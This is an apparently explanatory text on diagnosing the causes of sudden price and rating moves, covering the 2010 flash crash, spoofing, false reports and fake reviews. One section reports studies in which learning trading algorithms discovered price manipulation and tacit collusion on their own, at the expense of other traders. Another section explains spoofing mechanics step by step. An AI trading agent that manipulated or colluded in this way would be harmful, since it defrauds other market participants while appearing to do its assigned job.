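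Later reviewers may also copy what they see. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a randomized experiment on a news site where users vote on one another's comments. They gave some new comments one vote up and others one vote down. The extra vote up made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote up too, and raised the final score by 25% on average. The false vote down had no such lasting effect, because other users tended to correct it. Copying might be more common among buyers who haven't tried a product, because they have less information to judge it by than someone who can read a comment.

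Product reviews have one natural correction, because people who buy a bad product can complain. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, followed Amazon products whose sellers recruited fake reviewers through Facebook groups. The products' ratings rose briefly. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for new products. This suggests that fake reviews mostly promoted poor products and that disappointed customers eventually said so, though many people had already bought the products by then.

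This correction requires enough real customers to outweigh the fakes. In the blockchain records that Xiong and colleagues examined, fakes are so common and cheap that honest clients would have to leave a lot of unpaid feedback to restore accurate scores.

### Spoofing traders who read the order book

A manipulator can also mislead others without completing any misleading trades. Spoofing creates a false impression of supply or demand through orders the trader intends to cancel. The spoofer might enter large buy orders just below the best bid, wait for others to raise their prices, sell to them, and cancel the buy orders. In one case published by Britain's financial regulator in 2013, a trader allegedly pushed a price down to buy and then up to sell, all within 0.6 seconds.

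In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) studied this in a simulated market with two kinds of ordinary traders. Both get imprecise information about the asset's fundamental value. One kind ignores the order book and offers a price some random distance from its own valuation. The other, called a heuristic belief learner, uses recent orders to estimate how likely each price is to lead to a trade, and chooses the price with the highest expected gain.

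Suppose a learner values a share at 102 and is deciding whether to bid 100 or 101. It estimates a 60% chance of a trade at 100 and an 80% chance at 101. The expected gains are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so it bids 100. A spoofer then adds large buy orders, which make it look as if many others are competing for the same shares. The learner lowers its estimates to 30% and 70%. The expected gains are now 0.6 and 0.7, so it bids 101, even though it still values the share at 102.

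In an illustration by Wang and colleagues, one order makes demand look larger than supply. Near the current price, the order book holds offers to sell 47 shares and offers to buy 232. But 200 of those 232 are in a single order just behind the best bid, where their spoofer would place it. Without that order, buyers would account for 41% of the visible shares instead of 83%. The spoofer takes little risk, because other buyers at the best bid would have to trade first, and it can cancel before its turn comes.

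Wang and colleagues simulated hundreds of combinations of strategies to find out which ones traders would choose, looking for mixtures in which no trader could do better by switching. Without a spoofer, learning from the order book was the better choice in a range of markets. Learners also brought prices closer to fundamental value and increased the total gains from trade. But they made spoofing possible, since traders who ignore the order book can't be misled by it. When the researchers added a spoofer and let the traders choose again, fewer traders used the order book, but some still did. The market kept some of the benefits of learning, though the spoofer reduced the total gains from trade.

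An agent in this market therefore shouldn't respond to spoofing by ignoring other traders altogether. Wang and colleagues tested two defenses for traders that learn from the order book. One ignores orders at the price levels where spoofers are likely to place them. The other uses the whole order book but adjusts the trader's final price to correct for bias. In a related study of the same strategies, Wang, Hoang and Wellman (2020) found that ignoring selected levels made traders harder to spoof and left them about as competitive when no one was spoofing. Adjusting the price improved on ordinary learning with or without a spoofer, and combining the two strategies could work better still.

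These results depend on where the spoofer places its orders. The simulated spoofer always placed them one price step behind the best bid, but a real one could move them once it noticed that others were ignoring that level. Wang and colleagues did consider how spoofers might adapt to another defence, in which the exchange hides the price levels nearest the current price. More sophisticated spoofers could place test orders to discover the hidden prices, but the effort and risk outweighed the gains.

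Spoofing may also be more concentrated in certain shares than the simulation suggests. Wang and colleagues cite research on the Korea Exchange, where Lee and colleagues could match orders to individual accounts. Spoofers there usually chose smaller companies with volatile share prices and less transparent management. An agent should be more suspicious of a lopsided order book for that kind of company than for one of the country's largest.

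### Algorithms that learn to manipulate

In the simulation, the researchers programmed the spoofer to spoof. A trading algorithm can also discover manipulation by itself if that is its most profitable option. García Arenas (2025) worked out when a market-making algorithm should do so in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*. The algorithm can only place and cancel ordinary orders, and it learns which sequence of them earns the most while keeping its stock of shares under control.

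Suppose the market maker has too many shares and wants to sell. With a balanced order book, its sell order has a 30% chance of finding a buyer in the next few seconds. If it also places a large buy order, others see strong demand and expect the price to rise, so more of them hurry to buy and the chance rises to 40%. (These numbers are invented, but García Arenas found the same pattern in Nasdaq data.) However, someone might sell to the market maker's large buy order, leaving it with even more unwanted shares. The less concerned it is about that risk, the more often its best strategy includes manipulation. When García Arenas checked the conditions against Nasdaq data, the results implied that algorithms would learn to manipulate. In an extension with two market makers, their algorithms could also learn to coordinate.

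García Arenas calls this manipulation unintentional, though the algorithm is doing exactly what its owner asked, which is to maximize profit while limiting risk. The definition of manipulation as acting in order to mislead doesn't fit these cases well, because perhaps nobody wanted to mislead anyone. An agent reading the order book sees the same false signal either way, so it shouldn't rule out manipulation just because it can't think of anyone with a motive.

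In other simulations, algorithms carried out longer schemes, driving the price up and then selling to traders who followed the rise. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) describes an earlier example by Mizuta (2020), where a program that improved its strategy by trial and selection began to exploit simulated traders who bought whenever prices rose. The paper also suggests that manipulation could be profitable even without such followers, because an order's effect on the price doesn't grow in proportion to its size.

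Suppose an order for n shares moves the price by 0.1 × √n. An order for 100 shares moves it by 1, but an order for 1,000 moves it by only 3.16. Starting from a price of 100, a manipulator buys 100 shares ten times and raises the price to 110, paying an average of 105.5. It sells all 1,000 shares in one order at 106.84 and makes 1.34 a share. If price effects were proportional to size, the sale would bring the price back to 100 and the manipulator would lose money. It would also lose money if half the rise had faded before the sale, so other traders can defeat the scheme by correcting the price quickly.

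In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026), a small neural network traded among simulated retail investors who herded. It had no built-in rule for manipulation, but it discovered a four-phase manipulation cycle. A simpler kind of network found the same pattern and earned returns of up to 50%. As the title indicates, the cycle depended on how prices respond to order size.

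Several algorithms can also manipulate a price together without communicating. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) presents Dou's work with Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji on a simulated market with three groups. A few informed speculators can each affect the price, some investors buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, and a third group bets against mispricing but has limited resources. The speculators would profit most by buying together, letting the trend-following investors push the price above fundamental value, and then selling.

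Two problems should prevent speculators from inflating a price together. Once the price is far too high, each speculator wants to sell before the others do. And if one refuses to help inflate the price, no bubble forms, so the others have no good way to punish it. The researchers expected planning to matter, so they trained the speculators with reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that have led to rewards, and gave them a component for anticipating how today's trades affect later profits. The speculators learned to cooperate by reacting to certain price levels. When the followers responded strongly enough to price changes, the speculators created bubbles and sold at the followers' expense.

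Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes a typical episode in which fundamental value rises, the algorithms' purchases push the price above the new value, and the price then falls back to it. Part of the jump reflects the real change in value, and the rest is distortion. An agent that classifies the jump as either news or manipulation will be misled, because the speculators had real information and used it to start the bubble.

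Simpler versions of the algorithms, which reacted to past results without planning ahead, didn't follow this path, but they did learn to limit competition with one another. When noise was low, they traded cautiously because they had learned that aggressive trading would push the price past a threshold and provoke the others. When noise was high, they abandoned aggressive strategies after a few unlucky losses. In both cases they made less use of their information, so the price revealed less of it. An agent that saw a calm price could then underestimate how much others knew.

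Goldstein argues that such experiments should carry over to real markets fairly well, because these algorithms can't detect whether they are in a laboratory. But what they learn depends on the traders around them. The bubbles require followers who keep chasing prices, and real followers might stop after losing money a few times. Goldstein also acknowledges that researchers can't yet check the results against market data, because they don't know which traders use which algorithms.

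## What do flash crashes and other sudden price moves show?

Researchers can see every trader's orders and the reasons for them in a simulation, but investigators of a real crash have to reconstruct both from trading records and may still disagree years later. The most closely studied case is the American flash crash of 6 May 2010. It began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. They lost about 5% within five minutes, with no news to explain the fall, and had regained most of the loss by 3 pm. Shares fell too, and the Dow Jones index briefly dropped about 1,000 points.

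### A large sale and too few buyers

Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the flash crash together, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarizes their report. Investors were already worried that a European government might default, and by 2:30 pm the Dow was down about 2.5%. Waiting orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion. Then a mutual fund company, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion, apparently to hedge shares it owned.

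The company had sold a similar amount once before, over about five hours and partly by hand. This time it used an algorithm set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them, and futures fall about 3% |
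| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and futures fall another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | With only $58 million of buy orders left, the exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices soon start to rise |
| 2:51 | The algorithm stops selling |

High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell very often and seldom hold much for long. When these traders passed the same contracts back and forth, trading volume rose, and the fund's algorithm sold faster in response. For example, if 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would sell 1,800 in the next. If these traders resold contracts to one another until the volume reached 60,000, it would sell 5,400, even though no new buyer had arrived. The regulators concluded that high volume in volatile conditions is not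 a reliable sign that a market can absorb large orders.

The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 or so even faster, in the next six minutes, while prices were recovering. The sale therefore can't explain the crash without the shortage of buyers.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues measured that shortage using records that identify each of more than 15,000 trading accounts. They picked out accounts that had bought and sold throughout the previous three days without building up large positions. They called the 16 most active accounts high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. Together the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts. In the minutes before the crash, investors with longer horizons, as a group, sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought, five times what the high-frequency traders and market makers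 were willing to hold.

The high-frequency traders didn't change their behaviour as prices fell. Their second-by-second purchases and sales had the same statistical relationship to price changes as on the three previous days, whereas that relationship changed for the market makers. An agent looking for a sudden change in the high-frequency traders' strategy would therefore have found none. These traders had always kept a low limit on their holdings, but it rarely mattered on ordinary days.

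Kirilenko and colleagues also found that on the days before the crash, when high-frequency traders bought in one second, the price rose in the next and stayed higher for at least 20 seconds. They attribute this to fast traders accepting old offers before slower traders can withdraw them. Following the fast traders would have helped an agent predict the price a few seconds ahead but taught it very little about what the shares were worth.

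### What traders in other markets saw

Some traders bought E-minis cheaply and at the same time sold units of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, or shares in the companies in that index. They were betting that the prices would converge. Their sales spread the selling pressure from one futures contract to the shares of hundreds of companies. Someone who saw only the share market could have mistaken the falls for bad news from many separate sources, when much of the selling originated with one order in Chicago.

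Many firms' trading programs shut down automatically, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. According to the regulators' account, quoted in FOW, staff worried, for example, that the data might be wrong or that the exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave a firm with half of a hedged position. Because so many kinds of securities were falling at once, some feared "a cataclysmic event of which they were not yet aware". Some firms offered worse prices, others traded less, and some stopped bidding altogether.

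Their absence did more damage to individual shares than the original sale had done to the index. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 a minute later. It could trade at one cent because some firms with a duty to quote prices had left token offers to buy that they never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, but sales at 50% below the 2:40 price stood. Still, over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 prices.

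Traders had some reason to doubt their data. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) found in *The Flash Crash* that reports of some SPY trades reached the public record later and later, starting around when the crash began. When the delay passed 90 seconds, the rules required these trades to be labelled late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't tell current prices from old ones, and returned when they could. But frantic trading may equally have caused the delays. Aldrich and colleagues call the finding preliminary, and the regulators didn't consider data delays the main cause of the crash.

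The links between markets failed as well. Orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange near New York normally adjusted seven or eight milliseconds after a price change in Chicago. Aldrich and colleagues found no such response in the eight minutes after the pause, and for about three of those minutes SPY was up to five index points more expensive than the futures. They suspect that the traders who usually close such gaps had reached their risk limits. This also complicates the regulators' view that the pause helped, because prices reversed at that moment but normal coordination between the markets returned only at about 2:55.

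Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* (2019) gives the breakdown between markets a larger role. Traders who exploit price gaps normally connect a seller in one market to buyers in all the others. If those traders stop, the seller has to rely on the buyers left in its own market. Menkveld and Yueshen date the failure to about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, and describe their evidence as suggestive. An article in INSEAD Knowledge adds that the shares whose prices first stopped matching across exchanges were also the first to crash.

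Outsiders could see within 20 minutes that most of the fall had reversed, but they learned why prices had fallen much later. On the day of the crash, the SEC announced only a review of "unusual trading activity" (SEC, 2010). The regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and their main report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS*. Neither report mentioned the man whom the American government accused five years later of contributing to the crash.

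### The dispute over Navinder Sarao

Navinder Sarao traded E-minis from a bedroom in his parents' house in London. In a complaint, the CFTC (2015) alleged that he had modified a trading program to place four to six very large sell orders at once. The program kept the orders at least three or four price levels above the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to fill them, and it cancelled nearly all of them. On 6 May it ran continuously for more than two hours before the crash, with sell orders worth close to $200 million.

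Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and agreed to pay back $12.9 million in illegal profits. Prosecutors said he contributed to the instability behind the crash, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped the government pursue other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). The plea established that he had spoofed the market, but it also meant that no trial tested how much his orders contributed to the crash.

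Aldrich and colleagues tested that claim with the full order book. As the government said, sell orders greatly outnumbered buy orders in the hour before the crash. But the surplus was in the fifth to tenth price levels, while the levels closest to the current price looked fairly balanced. The researchers then measured how E-mini prices moved after similar changes on 34 days. When 2,400 sell contracts, Sarao's typical amount, appeared at levels four to seven, the price fell by an average of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) over the next five seconds. The crash was a fall of about 500 basis points, some 37,000 times as large.

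Aldrich and colleagues conclude that Sarao's orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash and find the regulators' original explanation sufficient. But their estimate is an average, mostly from days with plenty of buyers, and the same orders could have mattered more when few buyers remained. An expert for the government had also found significant effects from imbalances far from the current price. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out the possibility that some algorithms reacted to the distant orders and withdrew, setting off the fall.

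The two sides are also partly answering different questions. The CFTC alleged that Sarao contributed to the conditions that led to the crash, while Aldrich and colleagues mainly ask whether it would have happened without him. According to the CFTC, Sarao used the program on more than 400 trading days, so it clearly wasn't enough to cause a crash by itself. The mutual fund had also made a sale of similar size earlier without a crash. In both cases, the market's condition at the time mattered a great deal.

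An agent watching the order book that afternoon would have seen an unusual surplus of sell orders half an hour before the crash, but similar surpluses had appeared on several days in late April and early May with no crash following. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, the spoofer placed its orders one step behind the best price. A trader that learned to ignore only that level would still have counted Sarao's orders, which were at other levels.

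### False reports

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and, at 1:07 pm, falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 1% within roughly three minutes, temporarily erasing about $136 billion of market value. It recovered within minutes, as the agency's staff and then the White House denied the story.

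Some trading programs read news posts directly, while others responded only to the falling price. Public data can't show how much each kind sold. Based on price alone, the fall looked like evidence that many traders knew something, but it all resulted from one post.

Share prices could have fallen 1% even if traders thought the post was probably false. If a real attack would have cut prices by, say, 10%, a trader who gave the post a one-in-ten chance of being true would have valued shares 1% lower. Selling at that price could be reasonable for someone who had no time to check. It was a mistake to keep selling once the denial was out.

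The correction was fast because several people could refute the report immediately. Nobody could do this for the 2010 crash, since no single person knew the whole cause. An agent that sees a price jump in response to a report can ask who would know if the report were false, and how quickly they would say so. A false rumour about a small company's secret merger talks might take longer to correct, because the company might refuse to discuss it for weeks.

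False reports can also come true later. On 7 April 2025, posts on X wrongly claimed that Kevin Hassett, an adviser to President Trump, had said the president was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs. The S&P 500 had been falling, but within minutes it was more than 3% above its previous close. It lost the gain after the White House called the report fake. Two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries, and the index rose by 9.5%. An agent that judged its sources only by later events would have counted the false report as a good prediction.

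### When an exchange's own price triggers sales

On 10 October 2025, real news and a faulty signal moved prices within the same hour. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and investors sold shares and cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin fell from above $120,000 to around $105,000 that day. Many cryptocurrency traders borrow heavily, and an exchange's software automatically closes a borrower's position when the collateral no longer covers the risk. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions closed this way in 24 hours, a record.

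These forced sales followed a rule, as portfolio insurance had in 1987, and carried no information about value beyond the fall that triggered them. Binance, the largest exchange, had an additional problem. It let customers use USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, as collateral, and it valued this collateral using prices from its own order book. USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed much closer to a dollar on the main markets elsewhere.

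Suppose a customer has 100,000 USDe, worth one dollar each, as collateral and needs at least $80,000 to keep a position open. If the exchange's own price for USDe falls below 80 cents, its software closes the position, even if the tokens still sell for 97 cents elsewhere. When the software sells the collateral on the same exchange, it pushes the price there down further and puts other customers at risk.

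| Price used to value the collateral | Value of 100,000 USDe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00, the intended value | $100,000 | Position stays open |
| $0.97, an assumed price elsewhere | $97,000 | Position stays open |
| $0.65, the low on Binance | $65,000 | Software closes the position |

Binance paid about $283 million to customers who lost money because of USDe and two other tokens, and changed how it valued the tokens. It denied that they had caused the wider crash, saying that the market bottomed at about 21:20 UTC and the severe falls in the three tokens came after 21:36. Binance had an interest in this conclusion, but the order of events supports it, since a later fall can't have caused an earlier one. The tokens' prices on Binance could still have caused liquidations after 21:36 that would not have happened on an exchange with a broader price source.

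The tariff threat was public before the worst of the selling, so an outsider knew the original cause almost immediately. It was much harder to tell how much of the fall came from forced sales. For USDe, an agent could have compared prices on different exchanges within seconds. If a token trades at 65 cents on one exchange and close to a dollar elsewhere, the problem is more likely to be with that exchange than with the token. There was no such easy comparison for bitcoin, because it was falling everywhere.

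### Moves that carried information

When the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, the news spread quickly, but nobody had announced a cause. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) examined the shares of the shuttle's four main contractors. So many people wanted to sell shares in Morton Thiokol, which had made the solid-fuel boosters, that the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in them within the hour.

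| Company | Its part of the shuttle programme | Change in share price that day |
|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Solid-fuel boosters | −12% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | −3% |
| Rockwell | The shuttle and its main engines | −2% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | −2% |

In June, a presidential commission concluded that a seal in one of Thiokol's boosters had failed. Someone who read the prices on the first afternoon could have suspected Thiokol more than four months earlier. The difference between the companies was the useful evidence, because a delay to the shuttle programme would hurt all four. The other three fell by 2% to 3%, and investors' beliefs about Thiokol in particular would account for its further fall of about nine percentage points.

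The gap would be weaker evidence if Thiokol depended more on the shuttle than the others did. Maloney and Mulherin found no clear sign of insider selling. Engineers at Thiokol had worried about the seals and argued against the launch, but nobody has shown whether or how their knowledge reached the market. The price may instead have combined small pieces of expertise from many traders, such as knowledge of which parts of a rocket are most likely to explode.

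A more recent example, with a clearer suspect, comes from the prediction market Polymarket. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An account opened the month before had spent about $32,000 on contracts that would pay if Maduro left office by the end of January. The contracts paid out about $436,000, so the account had paid an average of just over 7 cents per dollar of payout. In April, federal prosecutors charged an American soldier with using classified information about the operation to place such bets.

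The price rose in the hours before the raid, but still implied only about a one-in-ten chance. In Kyle's model, an informed trader who wants to keep buying cheaply would cause this kind of small rise. A rise from 6% to 10%, for example, changes the odds by a factor of only 1.7. That is no larger than the 5-point changes that Rasooly and Rozzi produced on Manifold with random bets, so other traders couldn't have recognized informed buying from the size of the rise. They could see a new account's purchases at the time, because Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain. But new accounts often make large bets on unlikely events, and most of those bets lose.

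The outcome became public within hours of the last purchases, but the allegation about who had made them came more than three months later. An agent that had to act before the raid would have had to decide how much weight to give an anonymous buyer. The profit later made the account look much more suspicious than it could have beforehand. At a fair price of 7 cents a contract, about 7 out of every 100 buyers who know nothing will still win, and each of them will have multiplied their money about 14 times.

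### Why famous cases can't give base rates

These cases show that each explanation is possible and how it works. An agent can't use them to estimate how often each one applies, because they aren't a random sample. A crash that reverses in 20 minutes gets a name, an official inquiry and several academic papers. If a share drops by 5% and the company announces poor sales the next day, people treat the drop as part of the sales news, and hardly anyone studies it separately.

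Famous cases can mislead an agent about how often sudden moves carry no information. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 sudden moves carry information and 100 don't. If one in ten of the uninformed moves becomes famous, but only one in a hundred of the informed ones does, the famous cases will be ten uninformed moves and nine informed ones. An agent that treated these as a representative sample would put the chance that a move is uninformed at 53%, when the true figure is 10%.

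The famous examples of informed moves are a biased selection too. People remember Thiokol because investors sold the right company's shares. After another disaster, investors might sell the shares of a supplier that turns out to be blameless, and few people would retell that story. Similarly, journalists look for new accounts that placed large winning bets just before an event, and an account that lost $32,000 betting on a raid that never happened would attract little attention.

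Investigators also find some causes easier to explain than others. A hacked account leaves a timestamped false post, and a court case can identify one trader, but copying among thousands of ordinary investors leaves no such evidence. Even after a long inquiry, the list of causes may change, as it did when Sarao's name appeared five years after the crash.

To estimate how common each cause is, a researcher has to choose a size of move in advance and then examine every move at least that large, including those nobody remembers. An agent can do the same with its own records if it logs each jump when it happens, before anyone knows the cause. The frequencies will still differ between markets with different participants, such as a large share index, a cryptocurrency used as collateral on one exchange and a prediction market with a few dozen traders, so the most common cause in one is a poor starting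 point for the others.

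## Which observations tell the explanations apart?

An agent that has logged past jumps knows roughly how common each cause is. To identify the cause of a new jump, it also needs observations that are more probable under one cause than under the others. Several tests can provide such observations, but most are weaker evidence than they appear, and some produce results only after the agent has had to act.

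### Does news explain the move?

A price jump caused by public news should mostly last, while a drop caused by someone selling in a hurry should reverse once the selling ends. Researchers test this by sorting past price moves by whether news accompanied them, then following the price afterwards.

*Stock price reaction to news and no-news* (Chan, 2003) compared companies in the headlines with companies whose shares had moved similarly without public news. Prices kept drifting down after bad news, while extreme moves without news tended to reverse. *Stock Returns After Major Price Shocks* (Savor, 2012) used analysts' reports instead of headlines to identify news. It covered 166,470 occasions between 1995 and 2009 when an American share rose or fell in one day by over 10% more than expected. Nearly four in five of these moves had no report within a day before or after. Over the next 20 trading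 days, the moves without reports reversed by about 9.6% of their size, while those with reports continued slightly.

The result depends on what counts as news. When Savor used Chan's headlines, moves with news also reversed, though less than moves without news. Moves with analysts' reports continued only when the recommendations agreed with the direction of the move, and reversed when they disagreed. An agent should therefore read the news, because its existence alone is weaker evidence than its content.

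The most recent study, *Accounting for News* (Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi, 2026), also found small reversals in the share prices of American companies from 2014 to 2023. On 414,961 company-days without news, 4.6% of the price move reversed within a day and 7.3% within a week. On 406,233 company-days with filings about significant events, the moves did not reverse. But many traders evidently had unpublished information, because the unexplained moves also predicted how the businesses would do. A year later, growth in sales per share had matched 22% of the price move on days without news, compared with 27% on filing days.

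A 7.3% reversal can mean that more than 7.3% of these price movements were noise, because uninformed moves may not reverse completely within a week. If they reversed by only a quarter, like the random bets on Manifold, and informed moves didn't reverse at all, uninformed moves would make up about 29% of the movement.

Whether a price move continues or reverses also depends on the kind of news. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label 4.57 million articles about some 3,000 American shares. Between 6 and 20 trading days after publication, prices moved a further 0.22% in the direction of earnings news but reversed by 0.18% after product launches. These figures are relative to similar shares with neutral coverage. Without that comparison, the price move appeared to reverse by 0.62% after good news and to continue by 0.63% after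 bad news. Both effects almost vanished with the comparison, because most shares had lagged the benchmark whether or not they were in the news.

A search for news after a price jump will also find articles written because of the jump. Kargarzadeh and colleagues found that the price had typically moved about 1% in the story's direction in the days before news sites and commentators published it. Before company press releases, the price had hardly moved. An agent should check that a story appeared before the price moved and came from someone in a position to know.

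The pattern may also change over longer periods. The Rotman School of Management describes research in which shares that had suddenly risen lagged comparable shares over the next year, by 12% if few mutual funds owned them and by 4% if many did. Shares that had suddenly fallen also lagged, instead of recovering.

### What trading volume adds

Suppose a share falls from 100 to 98 on heavy selling. If the sellers were hedging and the share is still worth 100, buyers can expect to gain 2 as the price recovers. If the sellers knew it was worth 96 and the price reflects only half of what they know, the price should fall by another 2. *Dynamic Volume-Return Relation of Individual Stocks* (Llorente, Michaely and colleagues, 2000) uses this contrast to explain why high volume, which doesn't show why people traded, can precede either a reversal or a continuation.

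In daily data from two American exchanges, price moves on high-volume days tended to continue for smaller companies and for shares with a wide gap between bid and ask prices, where informed trading is probably more common. For larger companies, the moves mostly reversed. Moves also continued less when more analysts followed the company.

Medhat and Schmeling (2022), in *Short-term Momentum*, found almost the opposite using monthly data. Shares with high turnover kept moving in the previous month's direction, those with low turnover reversed, and the continuation was strongest among the largest and most liquid shares. The different time periods may explain part of the conflict. Savor found that volume added no significant information about later returns once the regression included analysts' reports, so volume may partly stand in for news. An agent should use a rule about volume only after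 testing it in the relevant market and over the relevant period.

### What happens before and after the jump

Volatility, the typical size of price changes, may show whether a jump came from an outside event or from feedback within the market. When each price change prompts trades that cause further changes, volatility should grow gradually before the jump. A jump caused by surprising news should instead come when the market is quiet.

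Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, looked for this difference in five years of minute-by-minute data on 300 shares. They grouped jumps that occurred close together and removed market-wide events, which left 106,680 groups, 1,073 of which began near company news. Volatility started rising up to 75 minutes before jumps without news, but it hardly rose before jumps with news and faded faster after them. In their fitted curves, the extra volatility an hour after a jump was about 6% of its level after one minute with news and 19% without.

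These are averages, and individual jumps are much harder to classify. The researchers tried to classify 5,782 groups of jumps with clear enough patterns, 321 of them near news. Given one jump near news and one that wasn't, their method ranked the two correctly about 72% of the time. A cut-off that caught two-thirds of the jumps near news would probably also catch about a third of the others, a likelihood ratio of 2. Passing this test would raise a jump's chance of being near news from 5.6% to only 11%.

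The test also can't separate some causes. If news leaks, trading picks up before the announcement and the jump looks self-generated. A mistyped order or a trade based on secret information can produce a jump without any build-up. *Riding Wavelets* (Aubrun, Morel and colleagues, 2024) analysed 37,452 jumps and found that around half had more activity after the jump than before, the pattern expected from outside news. Yet only 4.3% occurred within three minutes of any news in the paper's database.

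Researchers disagree about how to interpret price jumps that no news explains. *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) contrasts economists who suspect private or unmeasured news with physicists who point to debt, scarce liquidity and herding. The two views are compatible, since a little private information can set off a large move in a fragile market.

Marcaccioli and colleagues note that similar patterns occur outside finance, where Amazon book sales and YouTube views build up gradually when people influence one another and jump abruptly after outside publicity. An agent could look for a gradual build-up in product reviews. But a sudden burst wouldn't distinguish fake reviews from reviews prompted by a real product recall, because a paid attack would also start abruptly.

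### Did independent sources move too?

If a rating falls on one site but not on others, a platform fault or a local attack becomes more likely. The same comparison works for an asset's price on different exchanges, as it did for the USDe token in October 2025. Agreement between exchanges is weaker evidence than disagreement, because traders who profit from price gaps keep prices close together whatever caused the move.

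Different shares that jump together aren't necessarily independent either. Aubrun and colleagues found that 43% of jumps happened in the same minute as a jump in at least one other share. Some clearly had a common outside cause. On 24 September 2019, 248 shares jumped in the minute when Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump. But in many of the other large joint jumps, at least one share had become volatile beforehand while the rest were still quiet. The researchers suggest that traders treated the first share's jump as news, which made the other shares jump too. Their data was by the minute, so they couldn't see this happen trade by trade, and it's still possible that the shares had a common cause that was missing from the news feed.

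A second source is most useful when its contributors couldn't have seen the first. A supplier's rate of returned goods comes closer to this than another review site does, because bad reviews rarely lead customers to return parts that work.

### Who acted?

Knowing who moved first would often show which explanation is right, but most exchanges hide traders' identities. Observers can sometimes infer something from behaviour. In *Exploring the Nature of Trader Intuition*, Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts (2010) had people watch experimental markets with and without insiders. When insiders were present, people who were good at judging others' intentions were also better at predicting price changes. The researchers suggest that a statistical pattern may help, because large price changes tended to follow one another in these markets. An informed trader who knows others are looking for such patterns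 can try to avoid producing them.

On rating sites, an agent can often see more about each contributor. Each of the usual checks has a weakness:

- **Bursts.** Independent customers buy and complain at different times, so many bad reviews within an hour suggest coordination. But a platform may send its review reminders in batches, or a faulty shipment may reach many customers on the same day.
- **Account age.** Fake reviewers often need new accounts, because platforms delete the old ones. Real first-time customers also have new accounts, and an attacker can buy old ones.
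- **Verified purchases.** An attacker has to pay for the goods before leaving a verified review, which makes a large attack expensive. For a seller promoting its own products the cost is lower, because it can refund the reviewers and keep the sales revenue.

The same fact can mean different things in different places. A fall in a rating is less believable if it comes from a group of new accounts. But in a prediction market, a new account that makes one large bet may belong to an insider who doesn't want to use a known name, as prosecutors alleged after the Maduro raid.

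### Is the agent's own news already in the price?

If an agent has news of its own when it sees a jump, it has to decide whether others have already acted on the same news. *Uncertainty about What's in the Price* (Peress and Schmidt, 2021) shows how the direction of the last price move helps with that decision.

In their model, an asset's value has two independent parts. Suppose each is equally likely to add 10 or subtract 10. Dealers know one part, and the price already includes it. The agent learns that one part is +10 but doesn't know which one. There is a one-half probability that it is the part the dealers already know.

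If the price has just risen by 10, the odds are 2 to 1 that the agent's news is already in the price, because a rise was certain if the dealers know the same part as the agent and had a probability of one half if they know the other part. On average, the asset is then worth only 3.3 more than its price. If the price has fallen by 10, the dealers must know the other part, so the agent's news is not yet in the price and the asset is worth 10 more than its price.

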